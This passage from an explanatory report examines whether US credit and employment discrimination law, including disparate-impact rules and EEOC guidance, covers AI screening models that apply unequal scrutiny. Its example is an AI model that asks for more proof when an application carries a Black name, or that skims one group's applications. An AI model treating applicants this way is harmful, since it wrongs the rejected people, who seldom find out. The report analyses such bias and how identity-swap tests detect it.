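A lender could therefore break this rule if its model required more proof when an application had a Black name, even if the lender approved every application. Extra reasoning tokens alone might not break the rule, because the applicant must be treated "less favorably" and may never notice the extra tokens. The rule also covers only protected characteristics such as race and sex, so it would not help a student whose work is checked more harshly than a professor's.

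Recent changes to American policy mostly concern a different theory, disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be illegal because its results are unequal. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed this theory from the federal credit regulation, but adds that courts may not accept the regulator's reading. An identity swap instead tests whether the same application gets different treatment. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that using a neutral stand-in for race still counts as intentional discrimination.

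Disparate impact is also in dispute in employment law. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, were unconstitutional. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the statute. Workers can still sue under federal and state law, and New York has recently strengthened its own disparate-impact law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

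However that dispute is resolved, disparate impact doesn't cover unequal scrutiny that leaves hiring rates equal, because a claim has to start from unequal results. Treating applicants differently because of their race is still illegal in hiring, but someone who got the job anyway would probably find it hard to show what they had lost. The credit rule's explicit mention of investigation procedures would not help them.

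Equal hiring rates can hide losses to individuals. A model that skims one group's applications may accept the right number of people from that group but choose the wrong ones. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. A tool that separates strong from weak candidates in only one group does not measure this for the other. A rejected candidate is unlikely to discover the problem, because that takes access to the tool and a set of altered applications.
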